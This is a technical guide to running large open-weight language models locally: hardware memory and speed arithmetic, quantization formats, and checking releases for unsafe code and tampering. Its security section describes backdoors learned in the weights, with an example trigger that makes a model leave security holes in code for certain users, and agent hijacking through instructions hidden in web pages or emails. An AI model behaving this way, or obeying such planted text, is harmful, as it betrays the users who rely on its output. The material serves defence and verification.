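# Running a large open-weight language model locally and checking it for backdoors and unsafe code

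## What a model release contains and who could tamper with it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a comma. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer ends. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that the developer sets by training the model on a very large amount of text and that stay fixed afterwards.

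Most people use large language models through a website or programming interface that the developer runs. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and run the model themselves, whether or not the training data and training code are public. Running a trained model on hardware the user controls is called local inference, and its main attraction is that prompts need not go to the developer. However, the user, rather than the developer, then has to find machines large enough to run several hundred gigabytes of weights and the accompanying code, and decide how far to trust those files.

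An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one, although companies use the terms loosely. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) announced its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as "fully open-source" and released the code and weights under the permissive MIT licence. Mozilla.ai, in *Running an open-source LLM in 2025*, described DeepSeek's models as not completely open. The criteria for openness in the OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry include a datasheet, a peer-reviewed account of how the developer processed the data and trained the model, and approved licences that cover the data sources and the training code.

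Users can check ordinary open-source software for tampering by compiling the published source and comparing the result with the distributed program. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check R1's weights this way, because rebuilding them would require the training data, which DeepSeek has not released.

### The models in question

The main examples are four models from 2025.

| Model | Developer | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence |
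|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba Cloud | 29 April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 11 July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | Apache 2.0 |

The table has two columns for size because all four are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. The active parameters are the ones used to produce one token. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* lists 128 experts with 4 active at a time, and Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) gives the release date. The Qwen model's name includes both figures, 235B total and 22B active, as *Primers • Qwen3* explains. TestingCatalog's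 *Alibaba Cloud debuts 235B parameter Qwen 3 to challenge US model dominance* (2025) gives its release date and licence. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K2-Instruct-0905*, gives that model's size as one trillion total parameters. Later sections also mention DeepSeek-V3.1, a later 2025 model from DeepSeek.

The licences differ in one clause, which Moonshot added to the MIT text for Kimi K2. It requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2". Because of this clause, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the model open weights but not open source.

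The reported sizes of the 2026 successors range from 552 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026) to 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Kimi's site). DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a reported 1.6 trillion (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* developer page still describes that model as the company's most powerful open-weight model.

Much of what people run under the name "DeepSeek-R1" is a different model. Along with R1, DeepSeek published six much smaller "distilled" models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These are Qwen and Llama models (Llama is Meta's family) that DeepSeek trained further on text from R1. Their weights are different from R1's, so findings about R1 do not apply to them, or vice versa.

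### Inside the repository

Developers mostly publish models on the hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face. The hub stores models in repositories, which are folders with a recorded history of changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b repository is a well-organized first example.

Weights make up nearly all of the release's size. OpenAI split them into 15 files, called shards, of 4.1 to 4.6 GB each, about 65 GB in total. A small index file lists which shard holds which block of numbers. The whole repository is three times as large, at 196 GB, apparently because two other folders repeat the weights in different layouts. R1 comes in 163 shards. Both releases use safetensors, a weight file format that holds only numbers and a description of their layout. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads the file.

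The release also includes small files that specify how software should use the weights. The configuration file, about two kilobytes, describes the shape of the network, such as how many layers it has. A second settings file holds defaults for generating text, such as which token ends an answer. The tokenizer files list the pieces that text is split into and the number assigned to each.

The chat template is a small but important program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. It adds the markers that show who is speaking, which the model's input, a single sequence of tokens, would otherwise lack. OpenAI trained its two gpt-oss models on its own format, harmony, and warns that they do not work correctly with any other. The gpt-oss template is 16.7 kB, enough room for a fair amount of logic. R1 has no separate template file; its template is inside one of the tokenizer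 files, where a reader could easily overlook it.

R1's top-level files also include Python code, which gpt-oss-120b's do not. *deepseek-r1*, the user VarunBudhani's copy of the repository without the weights, contains a 77.6 kB file that defines the network and a 10.8 kB file that defines its configuration. Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models, did not directly support R1 when DeepSeek released it, and files like these can supply what the library lacks. They are remote code, meaning Python files in a model's repository that run on the user's machine once the user allows it with the trust_remote_code setting. The hub tags such repositories "custom_code", and DeepSeek's official R1 repository has this tag.

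People grant that permission too readily, and official instructions sometimes encourage it. DeepSeek's model card for R1 gives two commands for starting the same distilled Qwen model, one for each of two popular programs. Only the second command turns on trust_remote_code, so a user who copies it grants a permission that the model does not seem to need. DeepSeek's newer repository for V4.1-Flash has no custom_code tag, which suggests that this exposure may be disappearing.

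Any of these files can change after release. After first uploading gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI changed its chat template and its text-generation settings. The settings change made the marker for a tool call also stop the model's output. Developers also reissue weights under nearly the same name. Kimi K2 has a September 2025 version with the suffix 0905, and Willison's *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507* (2025) describes a July revision of the large Qwen3. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) reports that DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash in October 2026. A test result therefore applies only to the exact set of files tested, and anyone who relies on the result should record which set that was.

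### What the user adds

To run the model in a repository, the user needs a separate inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates text. Common engines are llama.cpp and Ollama on personal computers, and vLLM and SGLang on servers. The engine also manages the KV cache, the memory that stores intermediate results for the text processed so far. The cache grows as the text gets longer.

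Many users then connect tools such as web search, a file system, or a command line. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi-K2-Instruct* describes the usual arrangement, in which the user sends a list of available tools with each request and the model decides when and how to call them. The model still only produces text, but a program now carries out the tool calls in that text. This allows agent hijacking, in which an outsider, without tampering with the release, gets the model to follow instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or an email.

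### Unsafe code and learned backdoors

Two quite different things can be wrong with a downloaded model, and much of the confusion about "backdoored AI" comes from mixing them up.

One risk is unsafe code. A pickle file, a Python file in the repository or a flaw in the engine can let somebody else's program run on the user's machine. That program can steal passwords or delete files, possibly before the model produces any text. This is an ordinary computer security problem: people can read the code, scanners can search it for threats, and a locked-down machine limits the damage.

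The other is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the weights have learned and that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger can be a word, a date or a topic. For example, a model might write sound software for everyone except users who mention a certain company, and leave a security hole in the code it writes for them. A file scanner cannot detect this because the file contains only numbers, and nobody can read several hundred billion numbers and say what they will do. The weights cannot open a network connection or touch a disk, so they can do harm only through the model's output, when someone believes the answer, runs the code, or has given the model a tool that acts on it.

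The chat template is code, but it also controls the text the model receives, so someone who tampers with it can make a model with clean weights behave as if the weights had a backdoor.

Checks for backdoors and unsafe code both raise false alarms. A check's false-positive rate is the share of clean models, files or actions that it wrongly flags. This rate matters as much as the share of bad ones the check catches, because people start ignoring a scanner that flags everything.

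### Who could introduce them

The developer is the hardest party to guard against. It trained the weights and wrote the accompanying code, so it could deliberately put a backdoor in the weights or unsafe code in the release. It could also pass on a backdoor unknowingly if an outsider had slipped text into the training data. Verifying that the download is genuine doesn't help, because the genuine files may themselves be compromised. The user has to read the code, look at what outside reviewers found, test how the model behaves, and restrict what it can access in case those checks miss something.

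Repackagers could also tamper with a model. R1 is too large for most machines, so many people use a version that someone else has quantized, which means storing each number with fewer bits to save memory, with some loss of accuracy. Unsloth offers versions with as few as 1.58 bits per number (*DeepSeek-R1*). Such versions often come as GGUF, a single-file format that bundles the weights with settings and a chat template. Nothing suggests that Unsloth has altered R1 in any other way. But quantization changes the weights, so users can't verify them by comparing them directly with DeepSeek's files, and must rely on Unsloth's honesty and security as well as DeepSeek's. Users can avoid relying on Unsloth by converting the official files themselves. Otherwise, the converted file, including its template, is the one to inspect and test.

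Anyone can upload a copy of R1 to the hub, including an impostor. VarunBudhani has uploaded one. Another copy, under an unrelated name, has a change record titled *Duplicate from deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1* that credits DeepSeek's Shirong Ma as co-author, with the same username as on the official upload. Neither copy shows any sign of tampering, but a malicious one could look just like them. The word "verified" beside the latest change doesn't show that a repository is official, since it appears in VarunBudhani's repository as well as in OpenAI's. Users can instead check a file's provenance, the verifiable record of who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. For example, DeepSeek's repository shows a SHA-256 hash for the second of R1's shards, a fingerprint that software computes from the file's contents. If a downloaded copy of that shard has a different hash, it is not the same file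 as the one in DeepSeek's repository.

The last attacker may never touch the release, and can succeed even if the weights are sound. Inference engines are large programs that read complicated files and often accept requests over a network, and a bug in one can let an attacker take over the machine with a specially made file or request. The defences are updating the engine promptly, keeping it off the open internet and isolating it from everything valuable.

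### What changes when the model runs locally

Mozilla.ai describes three ways to use R1: a cloud company's managed service, servers that the user rents or owns, and a personal computer. With rented servers, prompts go to the company that provides the servers but need not go to DeepSeek. On a personal computer, the data stays on the machine unless software sends it out. A web-search tool sends out the model's queries, and malicious code in the repository could send out anything, so checking the code also helps protect confidentiality.

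Local files also stay the same until the user changes them, while a hosted model may change without the user doing anything. DeepSeek announced that from 14 September 2026 it would answer all requests for V4-Pro on its hosted service with V4.1-Flash, a model about a third the size, until a new Pro version was ready. A customer who had tested V4-Pro would then have been using an untested model under the old name, while local copies would not have changed. However, local copies also keep their old faults, including any that the developer has since fixed in its own copy.

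A backdoor in a model's weights comes with the download and responds to its trigger wherever the model runs. A local copy may lack the layer that a hosted service can add around the model, such as extra instructions, filters on the answers and staff who watch for abuse. A refusal or a strange answer in DeepSeek's app could come from that layer or from the weights, so a test of the app is weak evidence about the files on the hub.

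## Working out the memory and speed a model needs

To run a model, a machine must hold it in memory and move its weights to the processor fast enough to produce text at an acceptable speed. A user can calculate both requirements from a few published numbers before buying hardware or downloading several hundred gigabytes.

### The memory sum

Chavez, in *How to Calculate Hardware Requirements for Running LLMs Locally*, divides the memory into three parts:

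total memory = weights + KV cache + overhead

The weights are usually the largest part:

weights in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

DeepSeek published R1 in an 8-bit format, so its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 GB. Quantizing them to an average of 4.5 bits brings this down to about 377 GB.

The names of compressed formats are a poor guide to their size. Q4_K_M, a common one, stores some of the matrices at more than the 4 bits per number its name suggests. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives 404 GB as the memory that R1 needs in this format, or 4.8 bits per parameter. Chavez's rule of thumb for Q4_K_M, 0.55 bytes per parameter, would give 369 GB. That is only 9% too low, but a buyer who relied on it might choose a machine with 384 GB, which would not be enough. Adding up the file sizes on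 the download page is safer.

A mixture-of-experts model has to store all its parameters, even though it uses few of them at a time. R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes in detail. Of its 61 layers, 58 contain 256 "routed" experts each. For every token, a small component called the router scores the experts in a layer, and the eight with the highest scores process the token. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. This gives:

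all routed experts: 44 million × 256 × 58 ≈ 654 billion parameters

routed experts used for one token: 44 million × 8 × 58 ≈ 20 billion parameters

The other 17 billion or so parameters, including those for attention and for one "shared" expert per layer, process every token. Adding the 20 billion gives the 37 billion active parameters. The next token may need a different eight experts in every layer, and the software can't determine which ones until it reaches that layer, so all 654 billion have to be accessible.

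The second part of the sum is the KV cache. When a model processes a token, its attention layers look back at the earlier tokens. For each of those tokens, a layer needs a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which carries its information. The engine stores keys and values so that it need not recompute them at every step. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. In ordinary attention the cache takes up:

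KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × heads that store keys and values × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the engine stores both a key and a value. Several simultaneous conversations each need a cache of their own.

R1 has 128 heads with 128 numbers each. With ordinary attention and 2 bytes per number, it would need 2 × 61 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 4 MB per token. A text of 128,000 tokens, about the longest that DeepSeek-V3 can handle, would then take up 512 GB, more than the compressed weights. Many models reduce the cache by having groups of heads share keys and values. DeepSeek went further, with what it calls multi-head latent attention. Each layer multiplies the token's internal vector of 7,168 numbers by a learned matrix that shrinks it to 512 numbers. The engine caches these 512, plus 64 that encode the token's position. Other learned matrices can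 reconstruct the keys and values of all 128 heads from them. The formula becomes:

KV cache in bytes = layers × (512 + 64) × tokens × bytes per number

R1's key-value cache takes up 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figure, along with 328 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which both share keys and values among heads. For R1, a full context of 128,000 tokens takes up only 9 GB.

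The third part, overhead, covers the graphics driver, temporary results and the engine's own buffers. Chavez suggests allowing 1 to 1.5 GB, or 5 to 10% of the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). R1 with a full context therefore needs about 388 GB at 4.5 bits, 415 GB as an actual Q4_K_M file, and 682 GB in its original 8-bit format.

The smaller parts of the memory total matter when a model barely fits. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark Open, which takes up about 493 GB in a 4-bit format. Apple's machine learning team says the model cannot fit on a single 512 GB Mac once working memory is added.

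OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, and its 65 GB of weights fit on one 80 GB server GPU or a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so it needs about 1,000 GB at 8 bits per parameter and about 560 GB at 4.5 bits.

### The speed limit for generating text

To generate a token, the processor has to fetch every active parameter from memory. It then does very little with each one, just a multiplication and an addition, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. This gives a simple upper limit:

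tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

At 4.5 bits each, R1's 37 billion active parameters take up about 21 GB, which the computer must read from memory for every token. Apple's M3 Ultra desktop chip from 2025 reads about 800 GB a second, so it can generate at most about 38 tokens a second. If it had to read all of R1's parameters for every token, it would generate only about two a second. A PC with two channels of fast DDR5 memory reads about 100 GB a second, which limits it to about 5 tokens a second, and few such PCs could hold the model anyway. R1 is a reasoning model and writes out a long train of thought before it answers. If that takes 3,000 tokens, the user waits at least 80 seconds on the M3 Ultra and 10 minutes on the PC.

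Real machines fall short of the limit, some by a lot. Wang and colleagues measured R1 and Kimi K2 on a server with two processors and 24 memory modules, which has a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 GB a second. The laptop figures come from *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, and from uncsoft's benchmark collection, which is the source of the highest speed for gpt-oss-120b.

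| Model | Bandwidth | Read per token | Limit, tokens/s | Reported, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit | 1,228 GB/s | 37 GB | 33 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Q4_K_M | 1,228 GB/s | 22 GB | 55 | 28 |
| Kimi K2, 8-bit | 1,228 GB/s | 32 GB | 38 | 22.4 |
| 70-billion-parameter model without experts, 4-bit | 546 GB/s | 40 GB | 14 | 8–12 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 4-bit | 546 GB/s | 2.8 GB | 193 | 40–74 |

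The limit is a decent guide for models that read tens of gigabytes per token, which reach roughly half to nine-tenths of it. It is a bad guide for gpt-oss-120b, which reads so little per token that other work, such as starting each calculation on the GPU, probably takes up most of the time.

The two R1 rows show the same effect. The compressed copy reads 40% less data per token but runs only 30% faster. It would run 66% faster if all of the running time shrank with the data. On this server the main processor (CPU) handles the routed experts, and Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes about 60% of the time. If only that 60% shrinks with the data, the expected gain is 31%, close to the 30% they measured.

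Tom's Hardware found a similar gap when it compared two small computers. Apple's M4 Max has twice the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GB10 chip (546 GB/s against 273 GB/s) but generated only 27% to 82% more tokens per second, depending on the model.

Long texts slow generation further, because the processor also has to read the KV cache to generate each token. With a full context, R1 reads 9 GB of cache on top of 21 GB of weights. At a memory bandwidth of 800 GB a second, this lowers the limit from 38 tokens a second to 27. Wang and colleagues saw about the same relative drop on their server, from 28 tokens a second on short texts to 19 on texts of 128,000 tokens. The match is partly coincidental, since their server runs attention on a GPU with its own faster memory.

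Some engines get around the limit by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model check the guesses together, so one pass over the weights can yield more than one token. DeepSeek trained V3 with an extra module for this purpose. It is less clear whether guessing ahead helps when the experts are in ordinary memory, since each guessed token may need different experts. The home-server blog flesch.info reports, from impression rather than measurement, that it gives no benefit once the CPU is involved and may even slow things down. *Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Inference by Hiding Offloading Latency with Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports higher throughput from combining guessing ahead with offloading, but its system was designed for that combination.

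Sharing a machine also slows it down for each user, because two users' requests mostly need different experts and the machine has to read more data at each step. On Wang and colleagues' server, 8-bit R1 ran at 21.5 tokens a second for one user and about 17 each for two users at once.

### Reading a long prompt

The model has to process the whole prompt before it can write the first word of its answer. Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* that the speed of this step is limited by computation rather than memory bandwidth. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the processor can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to thousands of tokens. It then does thousands of calculations with each weight it fetches, instead of two.

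The prompt length at which this happens depends on the hardware. According to Wang and colleagues, current CPUs can do around 50 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, while generating a single token needs about two per byte. Computation therefore becomes the bottleneck once each expert handles about 25 tokens at a time. An R1 expert handles, on average, 8 of every 256 tokens, so this takes a prompt of about 800 tokens. Wang and colleagues put the point at roughly 512 tokens, and either length is a few pages of text.

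The minimum time for reading a prompt is:

seconds ≥ 2 × active parameters × prompt tokens ÷ operations per second

R1 needs about 2.4 quadrillion operations to process a prompt of 32,000 tokens, not counting attention to earlier tokens. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, can do up to 419 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it would need at least 6 seconds. Wang and colleagues processed a prompt of that length in just under 30 seconds with one of these cards. They estimate that KTransformers, an earlier engine that processes prompts on the CPU, would take 100 seconds.

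The two phases have different limits, so the best machine for one may not be the best for the other. In tests by Tom's Hardware with a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen family, the GB10 read prompts faster than the M4 Max but wrote answers more slowly. EXO Labs took advantage of this by connecting a GB10 to a Mac Studio, and Willison reports that the pair ran a small Llama model 2.8 times as fast.

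Many published speeds leave out prompt reading, which makes cheap hardware look better than it is. flesch.info tested a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters on a machine with a 12 GB graphics card and older DDR4 memory. The model wrote at a comfortable speed but took 3 minutes 40 seconds to read a 100-page document of 45,000 tokens. Five such cards, which could hold the whole model, took 13.5 seconds, while the CPU alone took 45 minutes. Slow prompt reading affects coding agents most, because each tool call can add thousands of tokens for the model to read.

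### Server GPUs

The fastest and most expensive option is to keep the entire model in the memory of server GPUs. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3,350 GB a second, and Chavez listed it at about $25,000 in spring 2026. R1's 8-bit weights would fill more than eight H100s. The Q4_K_M copy fits on eight with over 200 GB to spare. Eight cost about $200,000, not including the rest of the server. gpt-oss-120b fits on one.

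With that much bandwidth, the connections between the GPUs become the bottleneck, because every layer has to send each token's data to the GPUs that hold its experts. Zhao and colleagues calculated the resulting speed limit for a large installation with one expert per GPU, connected by a standard data-centre network. The transfers alone take about 15 milliseconds per token, which caps each user at 67 tokens a second. With Nvidia's much faster links, the theoretical cap rises to about 1,200. Spending this much makes far more sense for an organisation with many users than for one person.

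Nvidia also sells a desktop machine, the GB300 DGX Station, with 748 GB of memory, which is enough for R1 at 8 bits. TechRadar gives its price as almost $91,100.

### Unified-memory desktops

In Apple's computers the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, so the GPU can run models far larger than a graphics card could hold. The current Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip has up to 512 GB of memory at 1.2 TB a second, according to Apple (2026). It could hold the Q4_K_M copy of R1 and generate at most about 54 tokens a second. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling describes R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking as too large for a single machine. That is true of R1 at 8 bits, and of Kimi K2 even at 4.5 bits. Geerling connected several Macs to run them, which Apple also supports.

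In November 2026 the 512 GB Mac Studio cost at least $22,299. Two 256 GB machines with the same chip cost about $21,600 in total, but the language model has to be split between them. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio* (2026) put the delivery time at 13 to 15 weeks.

A newer model may be better value for anyone who doesn't need R1 itself. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 28 to 114 tokens a second on a 256 GB Mac Studio, with contexts from 1,000 to 195,000 tokens. Memory use peaked at 194 GB, using a heavily compressed copy that predicted tokens ahead, with one component of the model left on the solid-state drive.

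### Ordinary memory with one GPU

Expert offloading is a cheaper option that stores the routed experts separately from the rest of the model. The 17 billion parameters that R1 uses for every token take up only 17 GB at 8 bits, so they fit on one good consumer graphics card along with the KV cache. The 654 billion parameters in the routed experts go into ordinary memory, and the CPU runs them. The llama.cpp option `--cpu-moe` sets this up. On flesch.info's machine, it made generation two to three times faster than dividing the model layer by layer, but made prompt reading slightly slower.

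*Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Offloading* was an early paper on offloading. The best-known engine for it is KTransformers, which Chen, Xie and colleagues presented at the Symposium on Operating Systems Principles in 2025. Zhao and colleagues reported that KTransformers could run the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server costing about $10,000.

Later work addresses KTransformers' weak points. Wang and colleagues send the experts' weights through the GPU piece by piece when reading a long prompt, and leave them with the CPU when generating. On the same server and the same Q4_K_M copy of R1, their engine reached 28 tokens a second, compared with 22 for KTransformers and 14 for ik_llama.cpp, a variant of llama.cpp. *Apto* (2026) adapts the division of work to PCs also running other programs. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading*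 (2026) covers machines with several GPUs. KTransformers gains nothing from the extra GPUs because it fixes in advance where each expert runs. A version that instead fetched missing experts to the GPUs on demand went from 4 tokens a second on one GPU to 86.2 on eight.

Rising memory prices have weakened the case for this route. Wang and colleagues assumed that DDR5 costs about $3 per GB, a tenth of the price of server GPU memory. At that price, the 1,152 GB in their server would cost about $3,500. But memory costs rose roughly 350% in a year, according to figures from the market researcher IDC cited by TechRadar. If server memory rose as much, the same modules would now cost over $15,000.

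Apple's prices show the same jump. In March 2025 a Mac Studio with 512 GB cost $9,499. Apple withdrew that option in March 2026 and the 256 GB one by May. When the 512 GB option returned in November, the machine cost $12,800 more than it had in March 2025. The price of upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB rose from $9.62 to $37.26 per added gigabyte. 2025 advice on the cost of running R1 at home is therefore badly out of date.

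### Streaming experts from disk

If the experts don't fit in memory either, an engine can leave them on the solid-state drive and load the ones it needs for each token. The speed formula still applies, but with the drive's much lower bandwidth. At 4.5 bits per weight, R1 uses about 11.5 GB of routed experts per token, so reading them from a drive at 7 GB a second would limit it to roughly one token every 1.6 seconds. Keeping frequently used experts in memory makes this faster.

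In March 2026, Dan Woods ran Qwen3.5-397B on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory at over 5.5 tokens a second, as Willison (2026) describes in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*. The compressed model took up 120 GB on disk, and only 5.5 GB of it stayed in memory throughout. He had an AI coding agent run 90 experiments to optimise the program, starting from a 2023 paper by Apple on running models from flash storage.

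Woods gained part of the speed by storing the experts at 2 bits and cutting the number used per token from ten to four. Willison thought the evidence that quality had survived was rather weak, and the 2-bit version turned out to break tool calling. Woods then went back to 4 bits, which ran at 4.36 tokens a second. KTransformers also reached some of its best published speeds by changing which experts process a token. Such changes to a model can alter its answers, so a security test of the original does not fully cover the altered version.

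### What a top laptop can run

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that ran at 5 or more tokens a second on the most expensive MacBook Pro. It uses scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Over the two years, the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB and its memory bandwidth grew by about half.

| Date | Model | Score |
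|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The March 2025 entry can't be a record, because the previous model scored higher and still ran on the same laptop. The overall trend is still clear. The jump in 2025 came from mixture-of-experts models. The older models read about 40 GB per token and ran at around ten tokens a second, so anything larger would have been too slow. gpt-oss-120b has more parameters but reads far fewer of them for each token.

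DeepSeek V4 Flash's lead is doubtful on the laptop, because the scores are for uncompressed models on hosted services and it fits only with most of its experts at about 2 bits. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and needs only 15 GB at 4 bits, so it may be the better model in practice. It also leaves over 100 GB free for the KV cache and other programs.

### Recognising a shortage

The simplest failure is an out-of-memory error when the model loads. The weights may be too large, or the context setting may be too high. llama.cpp reserves memory for the whole KV cache at the start, so a model that won't load with a context of 128,000 tokens may load at 16,000.

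If a model loads but runs many times slower than expected, part of it has usually ended up in slower memory. Chavez puts the slowdown from spilling out of GPU memory into ordinary memory at roughly 5 to 15 times. This may happen without warning. flesch.info found that Intel's graphics cards move data to ordinary memory automatically, while the engine still reports that everything fits on the card. If the model is larger than ordinary memory too, llama.cpp's default settings let the operating system fetch pieces from the disk as needed, which flesch.info found too slow to be worth measuring. Woods's program avoided this slowdown because it was written to read from the disk efficiently. Comparing the measured speed with the bandwidth limit is a quick way to check for spilling. A large model that runs at a tenth of its limit has almost certainly spilled over.

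Other memory shortages appear only as the conversation grows. Some slowing is normal with a longer context, even when there is enough memory. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) measured Qwen3-Coder-Next on a 128 GB machine at 79.3 tokens a second with a context of 4,000 tokens and 48.2 with 64,000. Memory use rose only from 87.1 to 92.6 GB, so everything still fit. A sudden, sharp drop in speed at a particular length suggests that the growing cache has pushed something out of fast memory. In that case a shorter context or a smaller copy of the model will help, but a faster processor will not.

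## Choosing a compressed copy and the software to run it

The many quantized copies of R1 differ in how much accuracy they lose, and the number of bits is only part of the reason.

### How quantization works

A quantized file stores weights in short blocks, and all the weights in a block share a scale. In the example below, a block has eight weights and each gets 4 bits, enough for the whole numbers from −7 to 7. To get the scale, the software divides the largest weight, ignoring signs, by 7, which here gives 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1. It then divides every weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number, and stores the results along with the scale. When the engine needs the weights, it multiplies the stored numbers by the scale.

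| Original | 0.12 | −0.34 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.68 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 0.1 | 1.2 | −3.4 | 7.0 | 0.2 | −6.8 | 4.1 | −0.9 | 2.7 |
| Stored | 1 | −3 | 7 | 0 | −7 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Restored | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Error | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The average error is about 0.02. If each weight were stored in 2 bits as −1, 0 or 1, the scale would be 0.70, five of the eight weights would become zero, and the average error would rise to 0.14.

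Blocks are short because one large weight makes the whole block less precise. If the 0.70 were 7.0, the scale would be 1, and six of the other seven weights would become zero.

Most current methods do more than round to the nearest value. They run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find which weights affect its output most, and then choose the rounding that changes the output least. The widely used methods GPTQ and AWQ work this way, and llama.cpp has its own version, called the "importance matrix".

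### Why files are larger than their names suggest

The scales also take up space. In MXFP4, the format of gpt-oss, each block of 32 weights shares one 8-bit scale, as *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) explains. That adds a quarter of a bit per weight, for a total of 4.25 bits. llama.cpp's Q4_K format groups 256 weights into eight blocks of 32. Each block has a scale and an offset, which the format also quantizes, as *QATFactory* (2026) describes. These take 6 bits each, and the whole group stores two more 16-bit numbers, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight.

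The last letter of a name such as Q4_K_M stands for small, medium or large, and shows how many matrices get more bits than the rest. llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation lists the actual average bits per weight for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as 4.89 for Q4_K_M, 4.00 for Q3_K_M, 3.16 for Q2_K and 2.00 for IQ1_S, which is nominally a 1-bit format.

Mixed formats exist because some matrices are much more sensitive to compression than others, and in a mixture-of-experts model many of the sensitive ones are small. Raising all 17 billion of R1's parameters outside the routed experts from 2 bits to 6 would add only 8.5 GB to the file. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists the precision each format uses for each matrix. Unsloth's 2-bit copy of R1 keeps attention at 4 to 6 bits and stores almost all the expert weights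 at 2. llama.cpp's standard 2-bit format instead stores most of attention at 2 or 3 bits and a third of the expert weights at 3. Its file is 245 GB, compared with 228 GB for Unsloth's.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues list the Q4_K_M copy as 377G, measured in binary gigabytes. This equals 404 GB in the decimal units that most download pages use.

### Models released at 4 bits

Developers trained R1 and the first Kimi K2 at higher precision, and other people later compressed them to 4 bits. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss during training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the expert weights, which make up over 90% of the total, were already in MXFP4 during the later stages of training. *InfiX-V1* (2026) uses the same approach and describes how it works. At each training step, the software rounds the weights to 4 bits before computing the model's output, so the error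 it corrects includes the error from rounding. It then adjusts the unrounded weights as if no rounding had happened, because rounding gives no usable signal about which way to adjust them. The weights gradually reach values that still work after rounding.

Moonshot did this with 4-bit integers for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model it released after Kimi K2. Its model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, reports all benchmark scores at 4 bits, so the published scores apply to the files users download. NVIDIA's page on Kimi K3 describes the same kind of training with MXFP4.

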